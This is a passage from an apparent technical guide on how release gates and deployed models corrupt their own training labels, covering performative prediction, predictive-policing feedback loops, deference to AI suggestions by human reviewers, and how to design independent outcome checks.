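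If rewards count for less the later they arrive, the best policy accepts cases until the expected value of continuing is no longer positive, then stops. At first it accepts cases with an estimated success rate somewhat below c, because their outcomes are informative, and it becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. Stopping is final because no new outcomes arrive to change the estimate, so even this policy can give up on a good band after an unlucky start. If all rewards count equally over an unlimited future, the best policy always accepts each case with some positive probability, however bad the estimate looks. Wei also describes earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues that supports accepting some cases at random, which lets later policies reach the best rule, whereas a fixed cut-off may make them perform poorly.

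All of this assumes a fixed population, but deploying a model can change the cases it receives. Loan applicants may adjust their finances to suit a lender's model. In medicine, a prediction of high risk may lead to early treatment that prevents the disease. The study of such effects is called performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate that paper's central result and examine how much of it still holds when outcomes are visible only for accepted cases.

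Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the population that appears once the model is in use, and ℓ(x, y, θ) for the model's loss on a case. Repeated risk minimisation is the formal name for what many teams do anyway: deploy a model, collect fresh data, fit the next model to them, and repeat. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(X, Y, θ) over D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, so that retraining on the data it produces changes nothing.

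Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. ε measures how far the population shifts when the parameters change by one unit, β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) uses the same result to make confidence statements about models obtained by repeated retraining.

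To illustrate the theorem, suppose a venue's average attendance is 10 people plus half of the organisers' last forecast, and each new forecast is the average they just observed. Starting from 0, the forecasts go to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approach 20. The distance to 20 halves each time because the factor is 0.5. If attendance instead rose by 1.5 people for each person forecast, the forecasts would go to 10, 25 and 47.5, and keep growing without limit.

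A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. For example, if a team minimises measured error on decision labels, every threshold is stable. Valdrighi and colleagues note that a stable model can be far from the best available, but they aim for stability because finding the best model would require deliberate experiments.

### Retraining on accepted cases only

Perdomo's theorem assumes that the team sees outcomes for the whole population. Valdrighi and colleagues show how badly retraining can go when the team sees outcomes only for cases that score above a cut-off. Their Proposition 3.1 uses an example small enough to check by hand, in which the population never changes.

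Each case has one feature x, which is −1 for 90% of cases and 1 for the other 10%. Every case is positive, meaning the loan would be repaid or the output is correct. The model has one parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B. It gives a case the score θx and accepts it if the score is at least 0. Its predicted chance of a positive outcome is σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its loss function is log loss.

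If the team saw every outcome, the average loss would be

0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^−θ)

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive for every allowed θ, so the best choice is θ = 0. The model then scores every case 0 and correctly accepts all of them.

Suppose the deployed model has any θ above 0. It rejects cases with x = −1 because they score below 0, so the team sees only cases with x = 1, all of them positive. The average loss on these cases is log(1 + e^−θ), which keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining moves θ to B, the opposite end of the permitted range from the right answer. Later rounds change nothing, because the model at B accepts the same tenth of the population.

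With B = 5, the retrained model gives the rejected cases a 0.7% chance of being positive, when all of them are. Its average loss over the whole population is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. Its loss on the accepted cases is below 0.01, so a team that checked only those would think retraining had worked very well.

The proposition shows how large the gap can be, and the example is built to make it as large as possible. With a single weight and no intercept, the model cannot represent that every case is positive, so fitting the positive cases at x = 1 lowers its score for x = −1. If the model had an intercept, the accepted cases would determine only the sum of intercept and weight. The result would be less extreme, but the model's predictions for the rejected cases would still depend on how the fitting procedure happened to divide that sum.

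### A worst-case loss for unseen outcomes

The team still knows the features of the rejected cases. For each set of features x, Valdrighi and colleagues assume a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) on the chance of a positive outcome. If nothing is known about that chance, the limits are 0 and 1.

Let Δ(x, θ) be the loss if the outcome is positive minus the loss if it is negative. If the true chance of a positive outcome is a, the expected loss is ℓ(x, 0, θ) + a·Δ(x, θ). This is a straight line in a, so its highest value must lie at one of the two limits. Valdrighi and colleagues replace the higher of the two values by a smooth expression that is never smaller and exceeds it by at most log 2:

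worst-case loss = ℓ(x, 0, θ) + log(e^(l·Δ) + e^(u·Δ))

The retraining step then uses the ordinary loss for accepted cases and the worst-case loss for rejected ones.

For a logistic regression whose feature vectors have length at most R, one such step lands no further from the full-information step than

(R/γ) · (average of u(x) − l(x) over all cases, with accepted cases counted as 0)

If a gate withholds 60% of cases and the limits are 0 and 1, the distance between the limits, averaged over all cases, is 0.6. If the limits are 0.1 apart, the average is 0.06. Over many rounds, the distance to the stable model stays below κ/(1 − η), where κ is the largest one-step gap and η is Perdomo's factor εβ/γ. This bound guarantees that the method stays near the stable model, but doesn't show that it converges.

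The two-value example is a useful test, though Valdrighi and colleagues do not apply the method to it. With limits of 0 and 1, the worst-case step gives θ = log(10/9), or about 0.105, for any B larger than that. This is close to the correct value of 0 but still above it, so the model goes on rejecting 90% of the population. A small error in the parameters can leave every wrong rejection in place. If the team also knew that at least one in nine rejected cases was positive, the step would give exactly θ = 0 and the model would accept everyone.

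Valdrighi and colleagues derive better limits for rejected cases from similar accepted cases, assuming that the chance of a positive outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. If accepted applicants of a certain kind repay 80% of the time and L is 0.15, rejected applicants one unit away must repay between 65% and 95% of the time.

The bounds then depend on L, which cannot be determined from accepted cases. In the running example, the correct rate falls by 4 points between the two released bands. A team that took 4 points per band as the limit would place the next band between 91% and 99%, and miss the true value of 85%. A limit of 20 points, which the full range of bands requires, gives valid bounds of 75% and 100%, but the break-even rate of 80% lies between them, so the team still could not tell whether the next band is above break-even.

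Valdrighi and colleagues tested their method in a simulated lending market based on FICO credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, a logistic regression judged 100,000 applicants and accepted those with a predicted repayment chance of at least 50%. Credit scores then rose for applicants it judged likely to repay and fell for the others. A penalty discouraged differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants. Because the market was simulated, the researchers could retrain a reference model on every applicant's outcome and measure how close each method came to it.

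The worst-case method came closest to the reference model, with a parameter distance of 0.212 and almost the same loss. Retraining on accepted applicants alone left the model further away, and adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds barely helped. A doubly robust estimator, which combines a prediction model with inverse probability weights, diverged. Rejected applicants had no chance of acceptance, which violates the positivity assumption, so Valdrighi and colleagues had to use the model's predicted probability of repayment in the weights instead. They suspect that this violation caused the divergence.

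These results are encouraging, but the test was mild. By the end, the limits for rejected applicants averaged 0.16 and 0.24, far below the 50% cut-off, so most rejections were probably right. An over-strict gate would be a harder test. The loss is also little help in choosing L, since it was 0.336 whether the method used the true L of 0.15 or a value 50% too high or too low. The distance to the reference model was smallest with the value that was too low, for which the guarantee may not hold.

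To estimate L from data, Valdrighi and colleagues had to accept 2,000 applicants at random. Their estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true value, and the distance rose to 0.363 with hardly any increase in loss. Alternatively, an expert could name a safe upper limit for L. So a method meant to work without outcomes for rejected applicants still needs either a few of those outcomes or someone's judgment about them.

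### The predictive-policing urn

An older result shows that a data-collection loop can run away without a neural network or a changing population. Predictive-policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to those records. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this with PredPol, a commercial program, and found that it kept sending officers back to the same parts of Oakland. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved why this happens.

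Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each morning the officer draws a ball, goes to that area and puts the ball back. The officer discovers a crime there with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B, and a discovery adds a new ball of that area's colour to the urn. The assumptions favour the software, since officers discover crime at its true rate and nobody records a crime that did not happen. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would equal its share of crime.

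If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer can patrol forever without discovering this, because the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting number of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

If the rates differ, one area eventually gets everything. Let x be the current share of balls for A. Each new record shifts this share, on average, in proportion to

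(λ_A − λ_B) · x · (1 − x)

This has the same sign for every x between 0 and 1, so the share always drifts towards the area with more crime and can settle only at 0 or 1. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, about 52% of patrols would ideally go to B, but in the urn model, 100% end up going there.

B takes over very slowly in this urn, because the odds in its favour grow only as the eleventh root of its number of records. Starting from an even split and leaving chance aside, B reaches 90% of patrols after its records have multiplied about 31 billion times. For areas this similar, luck in the early draws would mostly determine where patrols went over any realistic period of policing. The takeover is faster when the areas differ more or the system forgets old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with estimated daily drug incidents of 3.69 and 2.82,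 removing 1% of the balls each round to imitate the software's limited memory. The correct share of patrols for the first neighbourhood was 56.7%, but within 1,000 days the urn was sending it nearly all of them.

Crimes that residents report are recorded wherever the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both follow the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first neighbourhood a share of about 59.9%, which is much better than 100% but still too high. They warn that real crime reports are noisy and skewed by area, so even their corrections may fail.

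Their correction discards records from each area in proportion to the share of patrols sent there. After an officer discovers a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds the record only if its colour differs from the first. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software drops 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in B. New records for each area then arrive in proportion to its true crime rate, whatever the current split, and the urn settles on the right shares. In a year-long simulation with PredPol, filtering its input this way brought its predictions to roughly the right level, although they remained noisy.

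The filter is a form of inverse probability weighting that discards records instead of giving them smaller weights. It is needed because the urn keeps a count of crimes but not of the visits that produced them; dividing crimes by visits would give the correct rates directly. A gate's outcome labels don't have this problem, since they record wrong releases as well as correct ones. But both filtering and reweighting depend on the officer's random draw, which gives each area some chance of a visit every day. If the officer always went to the area with more records, the other area would produce no new discoveries to filter or reweight.

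## Human overrides as labels

Most gates work alongside people who can override them. When a support agent releases an answer that the gate withheld, or an editor withdraws one that it released, the log gains a label that did not come from the gate. An override can also label a withheld output, which outcome records for released outputs cannot do. But overrides are usually rare, so the labels depend mostly on how the team treats outputs that nobody overrode.

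### What an override shows, and what its absence shows

An override shows that one person judged a case differently from the gate, and that person may be wrong. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) that experts' past decisions in hard fields such as medicine and child welfare are often mistaken. Organisations usually record only one expert's decision per case, and even when several experts agree, they may share the same error. An override may also have nothing to do with correctness, as when an editor withdraws a correct answer because it is rude.

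*Q-OIL* (2026) measured how often human corrections improved on a robot's actions. Eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and could take over at any time. They tended to take over when the robot had stalled, so a takeover was a fair sign that the robot was in trouble. But the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, which made it a weak guide to what the robot should have done instead.

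The absence of an override is harder to interpret. A reviewer may have read the output and agreed with the gate, or clicked past it without reading, or nobody may have opened it. These cases look the same in a log that records only overrides.

Some training methods treat the absence of a human override as agreement, but it is evidence of agreement only to the extent that the person would have overridden a mistake. *MILE* (2025) describes two earlier methods, IWR and Sirius, that train a robot on its own actions wherever the human did not step in. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that methods based solely on avoiding interventions do well when the interventions are highly informative and get worse as that signal weakens.

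### Copying the gate's decision where nobody reviewed

Suppose people review a random share r of all outputs and always judge correctly. For the rest, the team copies the gate's decision into the label column. Take a band of scores in which a share p of the outputs is correct. If the gate withholds the band, an output gets the label "correct" only if someone reviewed it and it was correct. If the gate releases the band, every unreviewed output also gets that label. The band therefore appears to have these correct rates:

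withheld band: r · p

released band: 1 − r + r · p

In the running example, where break-even is 80%, the strict gate wrongly withholds the 85% band, and a lenient gate might wrongly release the 70% band.

| Share reviewed | 85% band, if withheld, appears | 70% band, if released, appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% correct | 100% correct |
| 10% | 8.5% | 97% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 85% |
| 70% | 59.5% | 79% |
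| 95% | 80.8% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 70% |

The team relaxes the strict gate only if r · 0.85 exceeds 0.8, so people must review more than about 94% of cases. It tightens the lenient gate only if they review more than about 67%. If they review fewer than 80%, a withheld band would look too poor to release even if all its outputs were correct. A released band whose outputs were all wrong would still look good enough to keep if people reviewed fewer than 20% of them.

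With 10% reviewed, the log suggests that releasing the 85% band would lose 7,150 points. It would really gain 500.

Human reviews slow the drift that decision labels cause under the 95% precision rule. But if people review a share r of cases, only that share of the wrong releases shows up in the log, so a measured error of 5% corresponds to a true selective risk of 5% divided by r. If people review half of the cases, the gate drifts from 40% coverage to 69% and settles there, with 10% of its released outputs wrong. Below a review share of about 25%, the gate drifts until it releases everything. This takes 21 rounds of tuning with 10% of cases reviewed, compared with 18 with no review.

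### Keeping only the reviewed cases

The remedy is to discard the copied labels. If reviewers chose cases at random, the share of reviewed outputs in a band that are correct estimates p directly, whatever the gate decided. Reviewing a tenth of the 85% band yields 200 labels. Discarding the other 90% of the labels moves the estimate from 8.5% to about 85%, with a margin of about five percentage points either way, which is just enough to put the band above break-even.

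Statisticians call the situation in a withheld band learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes it as one where some positive cases are labelled and every other case could be positive or negative. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that a model that treats unlabelled cases as negative estimates the chance that a case is labelled, not the chance that it is positive.

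If the labelled cases are a random subset of the positive ones, *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a simple correction. Let s be 1 for a labelled case and y be 1 for a positive one, and let c be the label frequency, the share of positive cases that get a label. Then

Pr(y = 1 | x) = Pr(s = 1 | x) / c

For the gate, c is the review share r, and dividing 8.5% by 10% gives back 85%. But nobody can work out c from the labels alone, because a low rate of labels could mean few positive cases or little labelling. An override rate of 8.5% in a withheld band fits both a band that is 85% correct with a tenth reviewed and one that is 17% correct with half reviewed. A team can measure r by logging every review, including those in which the person agreed with the gate.

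### Queues, complaints and appeals

Reviewers seldom see a random sample of cases. Many teams send withheld outputs to a review queue and release the rest without review. If reviewers work through the whole queue, or a random part of it, their judgments show how often the outputs in each withheld band are correct, and a team with a strict gate would discover the 85% band. These judgments don't cover released outputs, so they wouldn't lead a team to tighten a lenient gate.

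A team could get labels on both sides of the threshold by combining the queue with later outcomes for released outputs. The two kinds of label need to be equally good. Pavlou and colleagues warn that a study overestimates both sensitivity and specificity if it checks positive test results with a better reference test and negative ones with a different test.

Complaints come from users who have seen a released output and think it is wrong. Suppose a quarter of the wrong releases lead to a complaint. The strict gate makes 120 wrong releases, so the team hears about 30. If the team counts all other releases as correct, selective risk appears to be 0.75% when it is actually 3.0%. Keeping only the reviewed cases makes the estimate worse here, because nearly every complaint concerns a wrong output and the gate would appear to be almost always wrong.

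Checked complaints provide a minimum number of wrong releases. They also allow a comparison between bands if users are equally likely to complain about an error in each. The 95% band would then produce 25 complaints and the 99% band 5, the same ratio as their true errors. But users complain about the errors they notice, and errors with high scores may be harder to notice.

Appeals are requests to release something the gate withheld, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose they appeal 20% of the correct withheld outputs and 5% of the wrong ones. The 85% band then produces 340 correct appeals and 15 wrong ones, so it appears 96% correct. The 70% band appears 90% correct, and the 50% band exactly 80%. A team that kept only these cases could conclude that it should release everything. The team can tell from the appeals that the gate withheld at least 820 correct outputs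 (the true number is 4,100), but not what share of any band is correct.

### Reviewers who see the gate's verdict first

Random selection is not enough if the reviewer's judgment leans on the gate's. Medical researchers call this diagnostic review bias: the person who reads the reference test already knows the result of the test under study. Pavlou and colleagues explain that a positive result may drive that person to search the reference more carefully for disease. In their example, Meadway and colleagues compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, and gave no indication that anyone had read the X-rays independently of the ultrasound. (In incorporation bias, by contrast, the test is itself part of the reference.)

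If reviewers adopt the gate's displayed verdict without thinking in a share d of cases and judge the rest correctly, then even among reviewed outputs, a withheld band appears correct at a rate of (1 − d) · p and a released band at d + (1 − d) · p. These are the earlier formulas with 1 − d in place of r. Reviewers who defer in more than about 6% of cases will keep the 85% band closed, even if they review every output in it. The team also can no longer discard the uninformative labels, because the log lists them as reviews.

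*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how often people defer to a model's suggestions. The 410 annotators assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and others unaided. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Unaided majorities chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, compared with 81 to 87% for majorities who had seen the suggestions. On average, seeing the suggestions removed about 70 to 80% of the disagreements with GPT-4.

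Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Unaided annotators applied one theme, about basing vaccine decisions on data, to 4 quotations, while those who had seen suggestions applied it to 19. Using several reviewers does not protect against this effect. Full agreement among the five annotators on GPT-4's suggestions rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which a team could easily mistake for reliability.

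The task was subjective, so the unaided labels were not necessarily right, and the annotators were not specialists. But specialists also follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard contradictory information. According to the review, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

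Wrong suggestions thus reduced the very experienced readers' correct ratings by about 45%. If a gate's reviewers deferred that often, the 85% band would appear to be 47% correct with every output reviewed. This is only an illustration, because the AI was simulated and its error rate, 12 wrong suggestions in the last 40 cases, may not resemble that of any real system.

Other clinical experiments found similar but smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. Some of that gap could arise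 because the AI fails on harder cases.

A display with effects like those in the X-ray experiment may well be worth having, because an AI that is usually right will improve the average diagnosis. But the resulting decisions are poor labels for judging that AI, because the errors that remain in them tend to be the AI's own, and comparing the AI with those decisions hides these errors.

The effect also appears in hiring. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés alongside simulated AI models with racial preferences. Without AI suggestions, participants' choices showed little bias, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the model was severely biased, they followed its picks around 90% of the time.

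Deference can also depend on the direction of the error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a mark of 5 out of 10 for work that deserved either 8 or 2. They had a checklist showing which answers were right. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed a colleague had given it chose marks about 1.4 points from the fair one, while those who believed an AI had given it were about 0.3 points (22%) further off. When the mark was too generous, who they believed had given it made no significant difference.

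A gate that withholds a correct output makes a harsh error. If reviewers of gates behave like these teachers, they will be slowest to correct the errors an over-strict gate makes. However, Goulas and colleagues compared an AI label with a human label, and every group saw a mark, so their 22% does not measure the full effect of showing a verdict.

Reviewers also miss errors for reasons unrelated to deference. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The study had no group that worked unaided, so we can't tell how many of those misses the AI's suggestions caused. Whatever the cause, overrides at a gate will be most complete for obvious mistakes.

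Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, but participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. In many review tools, reviewers can agree with one click but must fill in a form to override, so the lack of overrides in a log may partly reflect that design.

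### When people act on a model and their actions become its next labels

In medicine, acting on a wrong prediction can change the outcome. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, raised the problem that clinicians who act on an imperfect model alter the data used to train its successor. Their later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), gives an example from intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the patient's record, and the next model trains on that record.

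They define error amplification with one probability, q. When the model predicts death for a patient who would have survived, the recorded outcome becomes "died" with probability q. All other labels stay true. If q equals 1 − r, this is the formula for a released band, in which every wrong output that nobody reviews gets the label "correct". However, a team can still recheck a wrongly released answer years later, whereas nobody can learn from the hospital's records that the patient would have lived.

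Adam and colleagues simulated the loop with about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. They trained models to predict death within 48 hours and updated them every year up to 2019. They mostly set q to 1, the worst case, and did not observe real clinicians. The threshold that maximised F1 gave a false-alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 but a false-alarm rate of 9% led to better models on average after 2002, because it corrupted fewer labels. They also point out that a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, cannot detect the problem.

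Adam and colleagues simulated a model with a 20% false-alarm rate in which random corrections kept half of the false alarms from affecting the labels. At the first update, it corrupted about as many labels as a model with a 10% rate and no corrections, but it deteriorated considerably less. They explain that random corrections remove false alarms at every score, whereas a stricter threshold removes only those closest to it. This is only one simulation, but it favours spreading a gate's reviews over all scores instead of concentrating them near the threshold.

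Correct predictions can also corrupt labels if people act on them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that when people intervene based on an existing score, replacing it with a score fitted to the resulting data leads to miscalibration.

Proposed remedies resemble the advice to keep only reviewed cases. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing potentially confounded outcomes may reduce the contamination. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) recommends that outside experts confirm human diagnoses before anyone trains on them, or that doctors follow up with the patients. At a minimum, it advises training on cases where confidence in the decision is high enough. Both kinds of filtering make the labels cleaner, but the remaining cases are no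 longer a random sample and may well be easier.

### Two review tools

The documentation of two software tools illustrates how these issues arise in practice, but it is not evidence of how well either tool works. director-ai's *Online Calibration* describes a guardrail that releases or blocks language-model answers and adjusts its threshold using human feedback. For each reviewed answer, the guardrail stores the score, its own verdict and the human's verdict in separate fields, so it can record agreement as well as disagreement without merging the verdicts into one label.

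The tool reports false-positive and false-negative rates with 95% confidence intervals. Those hold for the whole deployment only if the reviewed answers are a random sample of its traffic and the reviewers judged them correctly and independently. The documented record has no field for why someone reviewed an answer or whether they had seen the verdict, so a user of the tool cannot check this afterwards. If the feedback consists mainly of complaints, a narrow interval will surround the wrong number. (The interval in the documentation's own example is also too narrow. For 3 false positives in 50 cases it gives 1.8 to 10.2%, while the Wilson formula it names gives about 2 to 16%.)

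LoopDesk's *Tuning thresholds* describes a tool that approves high-confidence items automatically and sends others to people. It plots the override rate in each confidence band and advises extending automatic approval until the next band's override rate exceeds a chosen tolerance, such as 1 to 3% for low-stakes replies to customers. The plot can reveal problems. For instance, if the override rate is the same in every band, the confidence score is not informative.

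An override rate equals an error rate only if it counts overrides per reviewed item and the reviewed items are representative of the band. The documentation does not say whether anyone ever reviews automatically approved items. If the tool divided overrides by all items in the band, reviewed or not, and people reviewed a random tenth of them, a band with 30% errors would show a 3% override rate and pass the tolerance for customer replies. If people reviewed only the high-confidence items that a risk flag had sent to them, the override rate would apply to flagged items and might be far higher than the error rate among the rest.

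### What an override record needs

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises hospitals to record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and to look at changes from correct to incorrect as well as the reverse. Records for a release gate need the same sequence, plus how the case reached a person.

| Field | What it allows the team to do |
|---|---|
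| Score, threshold and gate's decision at the time | Compare the human's judgment with the gate that was then running |
| Whether anyone reviewed the output | Separate agreement from silence |
| Route to review: random draw, queue, complaint, appeal or reviewer's own choice | Decide which other outputs the case can represent |
| For a random draw, the chance of selection | Weight the case correctly |
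| What the reviewer saw before judging | Set aside judgments that the gate's verdict may have influenced |
| First judgment and final decision | Count how often the verdict changed a reviewer's mind, and in which direction |
| Reason for the override | Separate wrong outputs from those with a poor tone or a policy problem |
| Reviewer and time of review | Find reviewers who almost never disagree |
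| Later outcome, if a check found one | Test the reviewer as well as the gate |

Outputs that nobody reviewed also need an entry, with "not reviewed" in the second field and the field for the human's judgment left blank. If the software fills that blank with the gate's decision by default, the data will again contain copied labels.

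## What makes an outcome check independent

An outcome check is useful to the extent that it can catch the gate's mistakes. Hiding the gate's verdict from reviewers keeps it from influencing their labels, but they can still make the same mistakes as the gate. For example, an invented court case that gets a high score because it looks real may also convince a lawyer who never saw the score.

### Three properties of a check

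Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, separate three properties of a reference standard that are easy to confuse. For a release gate they become:

- independence: the check had no access to the gate's inputs or verdict
- accuracy: the check is usually right about the thing it measures
- construct validity: the thing it measures is what the gate is meant to secure.

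A check on a text answer is never completely independent of the gate's input, because the checker has to read the same answer. But the check can use evidence that the score did not, such as the full statute, a run of the code, or a later event. Independence matters because real checks make mistakes, and without it these tend to be the same mistakes the gate makes. A perfectly accurate check would not need independence, because the checker would be right even after seeing the gate's verdict.

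In studies of tongue diagnosis after a stroke, the reference standard lacks only independence. Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine sort stroke patients into syndromes, and *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies of how well a patient's tongue indicates the syndrome. The reference standard was a set of national guidelines. Because the guidelines define the syndromes, a practitioner who applies them correctly cannot be wrong about the syndrome or be measuring something else. But their criteria include the tongue signs under study, which is incorporation bias. One group of signs had a pooled specificity of 0.97, and Huang and colleagues treat even this as agreement with existing practice, not diagnostic accuracy.

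Blinded three-dimensional imaging of teeth falls short as an outcome check only on accuracy. Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. Dentists look for it on flat X-rays or on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan. When a specialist reads the scan without seeing the X-ray or an AI system's output, the reading is independent of both and tests for the right disease. In a study of human cadavers, where researchers could examine the tissue itself, cone-beam CT found only 89% of cases.

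Two of the dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed fail only on construct validity. They labelled X-rays by the outcome of treatment three and nine years later. That outcome is independent of the image, and a dentist can record it accurately. But testing a model against it measures how well the model predicts the result of treatment, not how well it detects disease on the day of the X-ray.

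### Labels read from the same X-ray

Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for apical periodontitis. In 33 of them, the labels came from people reading the same image as the system, and in one more the source of the labels could not be established. These 34 studies make up 77% of the total. Only six used an independent reference suited to detection. None of the 11 systems that read cone-beam scans had labels independent of the scan.

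In the cadaver study, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of cases. Labels taken from an X-ray omit the lesions it doesn't show, so a system that reads the same X-ray can miss all of those lesions without lowering its score.

One commercial product family shows how large the gap might be. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against the consensus of an expert and a trainee who read the same 20 X-rays. In another study of 339 teeth, its sensitivity was 47.9% against two root-canal specialists' blind readings of cone-beam scans, while clinicians reading the X-rays reached 65.3%. The studies also differed in size, patients and design, so Alkhattab and Bokhary do not attribute the whole gap to the labels. Their figure of 77% describes only the studies they found, and no second person coded those studies independently.

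The human readers and the AI missed the same lesions because they worked from the same image, and only information from outside that image could have revealed the misses. There was no sign that the readers had seen the AI's output, so blinding them to it would not have helped.

Labels made from the same image are adequate if the claim is limited to what the image shows. Likewise, if a gate is meant to ensure only that every quotation appears in the retrieved passages, a team can check the quotations against those passages. To check that the legal advice is right, the team needs evidence from another source.

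### Why the error can go either way

An imperfect check can make a gate look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two make their mistakes on the same cases. Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what happens if a model simply reproduces a human reading. Let Se_H be the share of diseased teeth that the reader finds, and let Se_AI and Sp_AI be the model's sensitivity and specificity as measured against the reader. The model's true sensitivity is then

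Se_true = Se_AI · Se_H + (1 − Sp_AI) · (1 − Se_H)

The model flags most of the diseased teeth that the reader found, but it flags the ones the reader missed only at its false-alarm rate. Suppose the model has a sensitivity (Se_AI) of 90% and a specificity (Sp_AI) of 98% against the reader's labels, and the reader's own sensitivity (Se_H) is 27%. A paper would report the model's sensitivity as 90%, although its true sensitivity is about 26%.

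If the reader's errors are unrelated to the model's, the bias is in the opposite direction. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a result by Walter and colleagues that measured sensitivity is then always lower than true sensitivity, because the reader's mistakes count against the model even where the model was right.

The same reversal can happen in the running example, where the gate releases 3,880 correct outputs and 120 wrong ones. Suppose a checking model catches 90% of all wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 1% of correct ones. If it also catches 90% of the wrong releases, it rejects 108 of them and about 39 correct outputs, so selective risk appears to be 3.7% instead of the true 3.0%. But wrong releases are the errors that the gate's score failed to detect, and the checking model may miss the same ones. If it catches only 20% of them, it rejects 24 wrong outputs and about 39 correct ones, so selective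 risk appears to be 1.6% and the gate would pass a 2% ceiling.

The team cannot tell from the check's own verdicts which of these situations applies. To find out, it needs a better check on at least some of the released outputs.

### Tests, later events and blinded experts

Running a program against tests, or comparing a final answer with a known one, gives a verdict that does not depend on how convincing the output sounds. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used both as ground truth to study model judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. But code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and if one model writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading of the task can end up in both.

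An exact rule may also measure the wrong thing. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found this fault in a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The paper tested Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions about a text with probabilities rather than text. The benchmark's label depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it did not record whether the model had changed its answer to please the user. Giving Jev the true answer as well raised its AUROC on the official label from 0.540 to 0.941, but lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288 on a label for whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion. A team that relied on the official label would have adopted a change that made Jev much worse at detecting sycophancy.

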